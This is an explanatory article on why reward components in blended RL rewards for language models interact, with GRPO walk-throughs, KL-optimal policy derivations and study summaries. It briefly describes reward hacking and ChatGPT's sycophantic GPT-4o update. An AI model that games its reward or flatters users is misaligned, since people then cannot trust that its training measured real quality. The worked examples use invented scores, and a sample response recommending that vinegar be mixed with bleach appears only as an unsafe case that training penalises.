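# Why the effect of one reward component cannot be read off in isolation: "changing anything changes everything" in blended reward functions

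## The principle, and what a blended reward is

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule turns the output into a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. An answer should be correct, safe and helpful, and it may need a fixed layout so that other software can read it. Developers therefore usually write or train a separate score for each of these qualities and merge the scores into one number, called a *blended reward*. Each score that goes into it is a *reward component*.

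A team that has built a new reward component will want to try it alone before adding it to the blend. That trial may not show what model the full blend will produce because, as engineers at Google once warned about prediction systems, "changing anything changes everything."

### The principle

Sculley, Davydov and colleagues argued in *Machine Learning* (2014) that machine-learning systems are quick to build and expensive to maintain. They called this expense *technical debt*, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the long-term cost of moving fast in software engineering. Sculley, Holt and colleagues made the case again in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

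Both papers list *entanglement* among the sources of this debt. Ordinary programs have internal boundaries, so a programmer can rewrite one module and leave the others alone. A trained model lacks these boundaries because one fitting procedure sets all its parameters together. Suppose a model makes predictions from input features x1, ..., xn. Sculley and colleagues point out that if the distribution of x1 shifts, the importance, weights or use of the other n − 1 features may all change. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. This is true whether engineers retrain the model from scratch or let it adapt as data arrive.

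A small regression shows the mechanism. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat as b1 × (floor area) + b2 × (number of rooms), and larger flats have more rooms, at a rate of c rooms per square metre. If we drop the room count and refit the model, the coefficient on floor area changes from b1 to b1 + b2c, because floor area now also stands in for the number of rooms. If a square metre is worth €2,000, a room is worth €10,000, and flats gain one room for every 20 square metres, the coefficient rises from 2,000 to 2,500, even though a square metre itself is still worth €2,000.

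The same algebra shows that "changing anything changes everything" does not always hold. If c is zero, so that room count and floor area are uncorrelated, the coefficient does not change. Sculley and colleagues write that "No inputs are ever really independent", which may well be a fair description of production data at Google but is not a theorem. Their own more careful statement includes the word "may", which the slogan omits. The papers report the experience of people who ran such systems, without measuring how often entanglement occurs or how large its effects are. That experience is a good reason to check for entanglement rather than assume it.

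The principle covers hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each update), sampling methods, convergence thresholds, data selection, and "essentially every other possible tweak". It also applies to *ensembles*, sets of models whose predictions a system combines. An ensemble often works well because its members make different mistakes. Improving one member can therefore make the ensemble less accurate if that member's remaining errors correlate more strongly with the other members' errors. For example, suppose a system averages the predictions of two models, each with an error variance of 1 and no correlation between their errors. The average has an error variance of 0.5. An engineer then replaces the first model with a better one, which has an error variance of 0.81 but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the second model's. The error variance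 of the average rises to about 0.68, even though a test of the new model alone would have shown a clear improvement.

To limit this problem, Sculley and colleagues suggest isolating models from one another where the problem splits naturally into sub-problems, and otherwise watching for changes in prediction behaviour, using visualisation tools and metrics for separate slices of the data. *Machine Learning* contained a third suggestion, regularisation that makes any loss of predictive performance show up in the training objective, though Sculley and his co-authors thought this "far from a guarantee". Their advice on finding features that a system no longer needs is more relevant here. They recommend removing each feature in turn from the complete system and evaluating what remains, rather than running each feature by itself.

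All of this concerns input signals and training settings, and a reward component is different. A model uses its input features whenever it makes a prediction, but a language model doesn't take its reward as input at all. The reward acts only during training, by making some responses more likely and others less likely. The weights in a blended reward are arguably training settings, which the principle lists, but that wording is not evidence that the principle holds for rewards. Extending it to rewards requires a counterpart of c in the regression, some way for one component to change the effect of another. We should look for it in the training procedure.

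### The components of a blend

A user asks how much bleach to put in a 5-litre bucket of water when the label recommends 20 ml per litre. The answer is 100 ml. Four common types of reward component would each score a response to this prompt, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a working example of each. R1 is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering.

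A *verifier reward* comes from a program that checks the answer. Here the program would compare the final figure with 100 ml. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and checked it by rule. For programming contests, it ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

A *format reward* also comes from a program, but one that checks only the response's layout. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for enclosing its reasoning between two tags, so that a reader or another program could tell the reasoning from the answer. A response that gives harmful advice can still receive the full format reward.

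A *helpfulness reward* requires judgement, and developers usually get the reward from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which responses people or other AI systems would prefer. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. On the bleach question, a helpfulness reward model should give a higher score to a response that shows the multiplication than to one that only states a number.

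A *harmlessness reward* typically comes from a reward model too. DeepSeek trained its version on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A harmlessness reward should give a low score to a response that correctly computes 100 ml but then suggests adding vinegar to the bleach for extra strength, because the mixture releases chlorine gas.

Of R1's two reward models, the helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while the safety model also scores the reasoning. Both models predict a judgement, and their predictions can be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks for this reason.

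Write x for the prompt, y for the response, and r1, ..., rK for the components. The usual blend is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w1 r1(x, y) + w2 r2(x, y) + ... + wK rK(x, y)

The factors w1, ..., wK are the *weights* of the components. (The numbers inside a neural network are also called weights, but from here on those are *network weights*.) DeepSeek added accuracy and format scores with equal weight for R1-Zero, a precursor of R1. For R1, it also added a score for language consistency, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed and repaired training runs, describes a five-component reward for a model that answers questions by searching.

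A component's weight can also be zero for some prompts. In R1's training, each general query belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and DeepSeek scored responses to it with only that dataset's reward model. The two components therefore trained the same model without ever scoring the same response. In such a blend, the mix of prompts, like the weights, affects how much each component influences the model.

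### One training step

The *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. Training changes the policy a little at a time. The example below shows a single step on the bleach prompt, with invented scores. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used for R1.

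First the policy produces several responses, called *rollouts*, to the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 per question, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used 64. The example here uses four. Each reward component then scores every rollout, and the weighted sum of a rollout's scores is its blended reward.

| Rollout | Correct (weight 1) | Format (weight 0.5) | Helpful (weight 1) | Harmless (weight 1) | Blended reward | Advantage |
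|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 ml, tagged, clear | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 | +1.26 |
| B: 100 ml, no tags, very clear | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | +0.42 |
| C: 20 ml, tagged, vague | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.48 |
| D: 100 ml, tagged, very clear, recommends vinegar | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 | −0.21 |

The last column holds the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout did than its comparison set. GRPO takes the other rollouts for the same prompt as the comparison. It subtracts the group's mean reward (2.7 in this case) and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.47):

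advantage of rollout i = (Ri − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, instead trains a separate network, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network, but Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers often need far more samples per prompt, because GRPO calculates each sample's advantage only by comparing it with other samples for the same prompt.

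The algorithm then updates the network weights. A positive advantage makes the words of a rollout more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. Here, A and B become more likely, C becomes much less likely, and D becomes slightly less likely. When GRPO has only a final score, as here, it gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so the update also makes D's correct arithmetic less likely. GRPO also clips the update to limit how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy.

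One more force acts on the policy at every step. Developers keep a copy of the model, the *reference policy*, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and they charge the trained policy for moving away from it. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the resulting objective, averaged over prompts, as

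J = (average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. DeepSeek used a small one for R1, 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and it replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the anchor itself moved. With any β above zero, a run on "one component alone" is really a run on that component and the KL penalty.

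After the update, the process repeats with new prompts and rollouts from the slightly changed policy. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, each step used 32 questions and 512 rollouts. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps.

### Rewards that add up and behaviours that may not

If the team had trained on correctness alone, rollout D would have scored 1 against a group average of 0.75, and the update would have made the vinegar tip more likely. With the blended reward, the update makes it less likely. D's blended reward is 0.1 below the mean, which is exactly the sum of the components' contributions: +0.25 from correctness, +0.125 from format, +0.125 from helpfulness and −0.6 from harmlessness. Anyone with all four scores could have predicted this reversal, so it is not yet entanglement.

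When developers define the blended reward as a weighted sum, the weighted component rewards add up to it for every response. For any fixed policy, the average blended reward therefore equals the weighted sum of the average component rewards. This follows from the definition, so no experiment could contradict it. Some blends follow a different rule, such as rewarding style only when the answer is correct.

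A team that tests a component alone relies on something else. It trains one policy on the new component and measures some behaviour, say the share of dangerous suggestions. It then expects the change it saw to reappear when the component joins the blend. Write B(π) for the measured behaviour of a policy, π_k for the policy trained on component k alone, and π_R for the policy trained on the full blend. In its simplest form, with each component keeping the same weight alone as in the blend, the expectation is

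B(π_R) − B(π_ref) = the sum over all k of [B(π_k) − B(π_ref)]

The definition of R does not guarantee this. Rewards are additive for one fixed policy, but this equation compares K + 2 different policies. Each is the result of its own training run, except π_ref, which has had no such training.

The equation cannot hold in general. Suppose 30% of a model's answers show their working, and training on either of two components alone raises that share to 80%. Adding both changes to the starting point predicts 130%. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the effects on behaviour do not add up here, even if the rewards do.

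*SARL* (2026) compares three rewards for training a model on mathematics: one for correct answers, one for the structure of the reasoning, and an equal blend of the two. Under GRPO, the average score over four benchmarks was 71.66 with correctness alone, 72.16 with structure alone and 71.58 with the blend, which was lower than either reward alone. Under PPO, the blend scored 71.06, higher than either reward alone. In neither case did mixing the rewards equally produce a score between the two single-reward results. But the gaps are about a point or less, and the researchers note that they have no estimate of the variation between repeated runs, so chance could account for the whole pattern. Teams need this kind of comparison, but these results are weak evidence of how it usually turns out.

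*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff often test many small training adjustments independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate it before launch. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, went through this process. OpenAI also says that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour at the end of training. If so, testing a component alone, where it has all the weight, may not show how it affects behaviour in the blend.

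To decide whether to include a harmlessness component, the team may only need a test showing that the component still reduces dangerous suggestions when the others are present. To set the component's weight, the team also needs to know the size of the reduction. In either case, it has to specify which behaviour it cares about, because a component can change behaviours that it does not score. For example, DeepSeek-AI compared training with and without a language-consistency reward and found that the reward kept the language of the reasoning stable, left mathematics scores about the same, and slightly lowered coding scores, although it does not measure coding. The comparison used a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of R1, so it does not show how much the reward lowered coding scores in R1 itself.

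## Stating what one component contributes, and computing it in the simplest case

Suppose a team reports that a format reward raised its model's accuracy by two points. The report is incomplete, because the gain may depend on which other rewards the team was using. The *contribution* of a component is the change in a measured behaviour when a team adds the component to a stated set of others. Write B(S) for the behaviour of the policy trained on a set of components S, so that B(none) is the behaviour of the reference policy. Then

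contribution of component i to S = B(S and i) − B(S)

In a blend of four components, each component has eight contributions, one for every combination of the other three. Teams usually measure one of the following two. A *single-component run* trains on component i alone. Comparing the result with the reference policy gives i's contribution without the other components. A *leave-one-out run* trains on the full blend minus component i. Comparing the result with the policy trained on the full blend gives i's contribution when all the other components are present. DeepSeek's test of its language-consistency reward was in effect a leave-one-out comparison.

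For two components, the *interaction* is the part of their joint effect that the sum of their separate effects does not predict:

interaction = B(1 and 2) − B(1) − B(2) + B(none)

Rearranging the terms shows that the interaction equals component 1's contribution when component 2 is present minus its contribution when component 2 is absent. In a blend of two, this equals the error a team makes when it takes the result of a single-component run as that component's contribution to the blend. Two components are *separable* for a behaviour if their interaction is zero. The same pair can be separable for one behaviour and not for another, so calling two rewards separable makes little sense without saying which behaviour was measured.

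To estimate how large interactions are, we start with the case most favourable to separability. The blended reward is a plain weighted sum, the training algorithm finds the best possible policy, and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, regardless of what a real network could learn. If components interact even here, a better optimiser or a bigger model will not eliminate the interaction.

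### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. With the KL penalty written out, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The policy that maximises J is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the *normaliser*, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

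Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into J, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is better than every other policy. Dymetman traces the exponential form of π\* through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

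Now let R be a weighted sum. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w1 r1(y)/β) × ... × exp(wK rK(y)/β) / Z

Each component multiplies the probability of a response by a factor of its own, and Z then rescales everything. If we compare two particular responses a and b, Z cancels:

log[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + Σ wk [rk(a) − rk(b)] / β

In this case the components are perfectly separable, because each one shifts the log-odds between two responses by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the blend. A component therefore has no effect on a prompt where it gives every response the same score. For example, a harmlessness reward that gives 1.0 to every answer about long division will not change how the model answers those questions.

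Developers usually care about quantities like the share of dangerous answers or the average length, rather than the odds between two particular responses. These quantities are sums over many responses, and computing them requires Z, which depends on all the components together.

### An invented example with three responses

Suppose a user asks a question that has both a dangerous answer and a safe one, and the model can respond in only three ways. All the numbers here are invented. *Unsafe compliance* gives the user what they asked for and ignores the danger, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A *refusal* scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A *safe useful answer* scores 1 on both. The reference policy produces these responses with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and their lengths are 50, 100 and 300 words. With exp(w/β) = 10 for each component, a score of 1 on either multiplies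 a response's probability by 10 before the rescaling.

With helpfulness alone, the three probabilities become 6, 0.35 and 0.5 before rescaling. They sum to 6.85, so safe useful answers make up 0.5/6.85, or 7.3%. The other rows follow the same way.

| Trained on | Unsafe compliance | Refusal | Safe useful answer | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference policy) | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 80.0 |
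| Helpfulness | 87.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 70.8 |
| Safety | 13.0% | 76.1% | 10.9% | 115.2 |
| Both | 41.4% | 24.1% | 34.5% | 148.3 |

Helpfulness alone adds 2.3 percentage points to the share of safe useful answers, and safety alone adds 5.9. Adding both gains to the starting 5% gives 13.2%, but the actual share with both components is 34.5%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 21.3 points, which is 72% of the total change.

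This happens because the probabilities must sum to one. The helpfulness reward alone multiplies the weight of safe useful answers by 10, but it does the same for unsafe compliance, which was twelve times as common to begin with and so gets nearly all the added probability. The safety reward alone has the same problem with refusals. Both rewards together multiply the weight of safe useful answers by 100 before rescaling, but multiply the weights of unsafe compliance and refusals by only 10.

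A leave-one-out run gives very different numbers for the same components. Removing helpfulness from the blend lowers safe useful answers by 23.6 points, and removing safety lowers them by 27.2. These losses add up to 50.8 points, more than the 29.5 the blend gained, because each loss includes the whole interaction. The team can say what happens if it drops helpfulness, but no single number gives helpfulness's share of the gain.

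The single-component run is more misleading for mean length, because the effect reverses direction when the safety reward is present. Training on helpfulness alone shortens the mean response from 80 to 70.8 words, but adding helpfulness to the safety reward lengthens it from 115.2 to 148.3 words. A team that saw only the single-component run might reasonably conclude that its helpfulness reward favours brevity.

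The helpfulness reward has the same effect on the log-odds whether or not the safety reward is present. The reference policy produces one safe useful answer for every seven refusals, and adding the helpfulness reward changes that to ten for every seven in both cases. We could recover the bottom row of the table from the rows above it by multiplying each response's probabilities in the two single-component runs, dividing by its reference probability, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. This requires the team to keep the probability of every response, because a summary such as "safe useful answers rose to 7.3%" is not enough. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this product form, combining policies that each learn from one reward.

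### How a behaviour responds to a weight

The example shows that a contribution can change sign. To predict such a change, we need to know how a behaviour responds to a small increase in one weight.

Let f(y) be the measured behaviour of a single response. It could be the number of words, or 1 for a safe useful answer and 0 for anything else. Write E[f] for its average under the blended policy π\*. Differentiating the formula for π\* with respect to wi gives

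dπ\*(y)/dwi = π\*(y) × (ri(y) − E[ri]) / β

A response gains probability if it scores above the current average on component i, and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying by f(y) and summing over responses gives

dE[f]/dwi = Cov(f, ri) / β

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with a high score on component i also tend to have a high f. The identity is standard. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses it to state when optimising a proxy score stops helping: the proxy keeps rising, but its covariance with the true value has fallen to zero or below.

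The covariance is computed over responses sampled from the blended policy at its current weights. Measuring it under the reference policy gives a different quantity.

For a component that scores 0 or 1, the sign of the covariance depends only on whether the responses that score 1 have a higher average f than the rest. Under the reference policy in our example, helpful responses average 69 words, because most of them are short unsafe ones, while refusals are 100 words long. More weight on helpfulness therefore shortens the mean response. After safety training removes most of the unsafe responses, the remaining helpful ones average 164 words, so more weight on helpfulness lengthens the mean response. Whatever weight helpfulness already has, increasing it shortens the mean response when the safety factor is below 3 and lengthens it when the factor is above 3.

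There is some good news for people who test components alone. Suppose the behaviour we measure is the component's own score, so that f = ri. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative. In this idealised setting, then, raising the weight of a component never lowers its own mean score, whatever else is in the blend. In the example, helpfulness raises the share of helpful responses from 65% to 95% on its own, and from 24% to 76% when safety is present. The single-component run gets the size wrong, but it cannot get the direction wrong. A reversal like the one for length can happen only to behaviours that the component does not itself score. (Those include the quality a component was meant to measure, if its score is a poor guide to that quality.)

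How much does another component change this effect? Differentiating again, now with respect to wj, gives

d²E[f]/dwi dwj = E[(f − E[f]) (ri − E[ri]) (rj − E[rj])] / β²

Apart from β², the quantity on the right is the *third joint central moment* of f, ri and rj, which measures how the three deviate together from their averages. If it is positive, more weight on component j makes component i's effect on the behaviour more positive. If it is zero across the range of weights a team is considering, the two components are separable for that behaviour. This moment is also called the third-order *joint cumulant*, and *Multivariate interactions modeling through their manifestations* (2014) interprets joint cumulants as summary measures of additive interaction among variables. A three-way interaction among components would involve a fourth-order cumulant, which is harder to write down because cumulants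 and central moments agree only at orders 2 and 3, as *Combinatorics of Partial Derivatives* notes.

In the example, the third moment of safe useful answers, helpfulness and safety under the reference policy is 0.021. Multiplying it by the product of the two weights over β², which is (log 10)², gives a predicted interaction of 11 points, but the true interaction was 21. The two differ because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in the weights, and a tenfold factor is large enough that the third moment changes as the policy moves.

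For changes of any size there is an exact formula. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, study how to steer a generative model with several imperfect rewards when the true one is unavailable, and their first theorem includes the identity we need. In the present notation, let mi(y) = exp(wi ri(y)/β), divided by its average under the policy trained on S. Then

contribution of component i to S = Cov(f, mi), taken under the policy trained on S

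A single-component run and a leave-one-out comparison apply the same factor exp(wi ri/β) to each response, but they start from different policies. The single-component run starts from the reference policy, while the leave-one-out comparison starts from the policy that the rest of the blend produces. If the rest of the blend has changed which responses are common, the two results need not agree.

### What happens in real training runs

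So far this is algebra about a policy that no one can train. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, come closest to testing it. They derive the covariance formula for a single training step. If a step changes the policy as far as a KL penalty of strength 1/η allows, then the mean score on component m changes by approximately

η × Σ wj Cov(rm, rj)

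with each covariance taken among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. One term in the sum is component m's own variance, which helps it. The other terms may be negative, and if they are large enough, component m declines even though it is part of the reward. Lu and Jiang point out that the sign can also flip during training, because the covariances depend on the current policy.

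They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Final accuracy was 0.535 with the accuracy reward alone, 0.134 with clarity alone, 0.000 with conciseness alone and 0.359 with all three. Lu and Jiang report that accuracy in the blended run rose by 0.34, which implies a starting point of about 0.02. Adding the changes from the three single-reward runs to that starting point gives a predicted accuracy of about 0.63. The blended run fell short of this by roughly 0.27, which is too much to be noise, since the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.05 or less.

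Part of the shortfall may be due to dilution rather than interaction, because the accuracy reward has all the weight when it is used alone but shares it in a blend. The gap was also still small between steps 20 and 40, when accuracy was 0.51 with the accuracy reward alone and 0.47 with the blend. In a short trial, the two runs would have looked nearly equal.

The effect of the same rewards depended heavily on the starting model. Lu and Jiang compared ten ways of combining the rewards on three small models. They counted *interference* whenever one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, which is a looser notion than interaction as defined above. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference. Eighteen of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One should expect the starting model to matter if the covariances depend on the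 policy.

The covariance was less reliable as a warning that a component's score would fall. When Lu and Jiang trained on instruction-following prompts, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the blended reward on 42% of prompts. Its score fell by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the score for following constraints rose by 0.19. That fits the formula, though the decline is small. But in the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. On a summarisation task, the score for covering the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054, with a negative covariance on only 1.9% of prompts.

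Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the formula describing only one step. I doubt that this fully explains them. If every step were small and followed the formula, and the covariance stayed positive, the score would rise at every step and could not end far below its peak. Something else must have gone wrong. Perhaps the steps were too large for the approximation, the network could not make the change that the formula describes, or the test prompts behaved differently from the training prompts. The idealised case shows that we should expect interactions even under perfect training, but it does not cover all the ways they arise.

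### Where the principle has little force

"Changing anything changes everything" is too strong even so, and the formulas show where it fails.

Suppose that, for each prompt, two reward components such as format and correctness are statistically independent under the reference policy, so well-formatted responses are just as likely to be correct as badly formatted ones. The blended policy multiplies each response's probability by one factor for format and another for correctness, which keeps the two independent after training. The share of correct answers then depends only on the weight of the correctness reward, and a team could tune the format reward without affecting accuracy.

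The two components' effects on their joint success rate do not add. Suppose half of the responses are correct, half have the right format, and each reward alone raises its own share to 90%. Responses that are both correct and well formatted make up 25% at the start, 45% after training on either reward, and 81% after training on both. Adding the two separate gains of 20 points to the starting 25% predicts only 65%. The components are therefore separable for each one's mean score, but not for the rate of correct answers that the team's software can read, which is probably what the team wants to improve.

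The components only need to be independent within each prompt. Suppose correctness and format are independent on every prompt, with 90% of responses correct and 90% well formatted on easy prompts, and 10% and 10% on hard ones. If the team pools equal numbers of responses from easy and hard prompts, it will find a correlation of 0.64 between correctness and format. That correlation is harmless in the idealised case, because training moves probability only between responses to the same prompt. For the same reason, two components that never score the same prompt don't interact. DeepSeek's helpfulness and safety rewards for R1 never scored the same general query, but they could still interact because R1, unlike the idealised policy, is a single network.

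For graded scores, zero correlation is weaker than independence. Suppose the brevity score of a response is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and only responses scoring 0.5 are clear. Brevity and clarity are then uncorrelated, and a slight reward for brevity has almost no effect on clarity, but a strong one reduces clarity because it pushes the policy towards the shortest responses, which are unclear.

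Two components that produce similar models are not necessarily separable. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B on single objectives. Measured by KL divergence, the model trained only on accuracy stayed close to the one trained only on clarity, while the model trained only on conciseness drifted away from both. The paper takes the closeness as a sign of strong synergy between accuracy and clarity. That may be right, but two identical rewards would also produce identical models, and they would certainly interact. If the two components that each raised the share of answers showing their working from 30% to 80% were identical, the formula for π\* would give 97% for both together, whereas adding their separate gains would give an impossible 130%.

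The other favourable case is small weights. If we expand a behaviour around the reference policy, each component's separate effect is proportional to its weight divided by β, and the interaction of two components is proportional to the product of two such ratios. Halving every weight therefore halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. In the three-response example, the interaction was 72% of the total change in safe useful answers when each component had a factor of 10. It is 29% with a factor of 2 and about 4% with a factor of 1.1. At 1.1 the problem with length also goes away, because helpfulness shortens the mean response by 0.7 words alone and by 0.6 words when safety is present.

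This is useful in practice only when the weight divided by β is small, and β is often tiny. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, so a reward of weight 1 would multiply the odds by exp(25), or about 70 billion, if training ever reached the optimum. With R1's value of 0.001, the factor would be exp(1000). In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses the limit with no regularisation. If several responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small bonus that breaks the tie can make the optimal policy jump from one response to another. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, restores smoothness, so that small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy. A KL penalty also restores smoothness, but a weak penalty leaves the policy more sensitive to small rewards. A format bonus worth only 0.001 would multiply the odds by 1.025 at *DeepSeekMath*'s setting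 and by 2.7 at R1's.

Real training runs stop long before they reach such an optimum, so the small-weight case is closer to practice than it appears from these numbers. Each of Lu and Jiang's idealised steps multiplies the odds by a modest factor, and these factors compound. Early in training, the policy has changed little and the separate effects dominate. But developers train a model to change its behaviour substantially, and once it has changed that much, the approximation may no longer hold.

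A small weight on the *new* component makes its effect small, but the sign of that effect still depends on the policy that the other components have produced. I think this is the point most likely to mislead a careful team. If helpfulness has a factor of only 1.1 in the example and safety stays at 10, helpfulness alone still shortens the mean response by 0.7 words, but adding it to the safety reward lengthens the mean response by 1.1 words.

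## Checking the rule that combines the scores

The previous section assumed that the blended reward is a weighted sum, but many blends combine the scores differently. Some give credit for good style only when the answer is correct, some multiply the scores, and some maximise one score while keeping another above a fixed level. In each case, the value of a point on one component depends on the score for another, so the components are entangled before training begins. This source of entanglement is the easiest to check, because a team only has to read its own reward function.

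*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how teams manage reinforcement-learning runs, treats combining scores as a separate task from making each scorer reliable. This separation is sensible because accurate scores can still produce a bad ranking of responses when combined.

### How the rule changes the ranking

A *gate* pays one component only when another has reached a threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write a gate on component k as

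r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where component l controls the gate and t is the threshold. A *product* multiplies the scores together, and a *minimum* takes the lowest one. The table applies these rules to the four invented answers to the bleach question, with the same component scores as before. Here the gate pays for format, helpfulness and harmlessness only when the answer is correct. The product and the minimum use unweighted scores.

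| Rollout | Weighted sum | Gate on correctness | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, tagged, clear | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| B: correct, no tags, very clear | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C: wrong, tagged, vague | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: correct, tagged, recommends vinegar | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Group mean | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.245 | 0.25 |

Under the sum, D fell just below the group mean, so the update made the vinegar tip slightly less likely. The gate leaves D's reward at 2.6 but cuts C's to zero, which lowers the mean to 2.2. D is now above the mean, so the update makes the vinegar tip more likely, even though the harmlessness score and its weight have not changed. D passes the gate because its arithmetic is right, and the gate checks only the arithmetic. If the gate also required a harmlessness score of at least 0.5, D would keep only its one point for correctness and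 fall well below the mean.

The product and the minimum create a different problem by giving B a score of zero for its missing tags. B then ranks below D, so a formatting mistake lowers the score more than advice that produces chlorine gas. A team could miss this if it tested the format and harmlessness rewards only separately.

Weights also don't affect the ranking when the scores are multiplied, because doubling one component's weight doubles the reward of every response. When the rule takes the minimum, only the lowest score counts, so improving on any other component doesn't raise the reward.

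### What a gated component pays

Suppose a team pays a format bonus of 0.5, but only for correct answers. The expected bonus for a formatted response is then

0.5 × (share of formatted responses that are correct)

Formatting a response adds an average of 0.05 to the reward at 10% accuracy and 0.45 at 90% accuracy, nine times as much, even though the code is the same. A team that starts from a stronger model or chooses easier problems therefore also strengthens its format reward. The average bonus also grows during a run if accuracy rises.

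The team could try to test this bonus alone in two ways, but neither would test the function that the blend contains. Removing both the correctness reward and the gate would leave a bonus for every formatted response, including wrong ones. Removing the correctness reward but keeping the gate would leave a bonus for responses that are both correct and formatted, so the bonus would also train correctness.

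The idealised policy from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose again that half the responses are correct, half have the right format, correctness and format are independent, and each reward multiplies a response's probability by nine before rescaling.

| Trained on | Correct | Formatted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Correctness | 90% | 50% | 45% |
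| Format, without the gate | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Format, with the gate | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Correctness plus format, as a sum | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Correctness plus gated format | 98% | 89% | 88% |

With a sum, adding the format reward leaves accuracy at 90%. With a gate that gives the format bonus only for correct answers, adding it raises accuracy to 98%, because the bonus is now a second reward for being correct. One version of the single-component run predicts no change in accuracy and the other predicts a gain of 33 points, but the actual gain with the gate is 8 points.

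In a plain sum, each component shifts the log-odds between any two responses by a fixed amount. With the gate, the effect of the formatting bonus depends on whether the responses are correct. Among correct responses, the bonus multiplies the odds of a formatted response against an unformatted one by nine, and among wrong responses it does nothing. The gate also complicates a leave-one-out run when the omitted component controls it, because the team must decide whether to keep the gate.

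### Changing a weight or adding a condition

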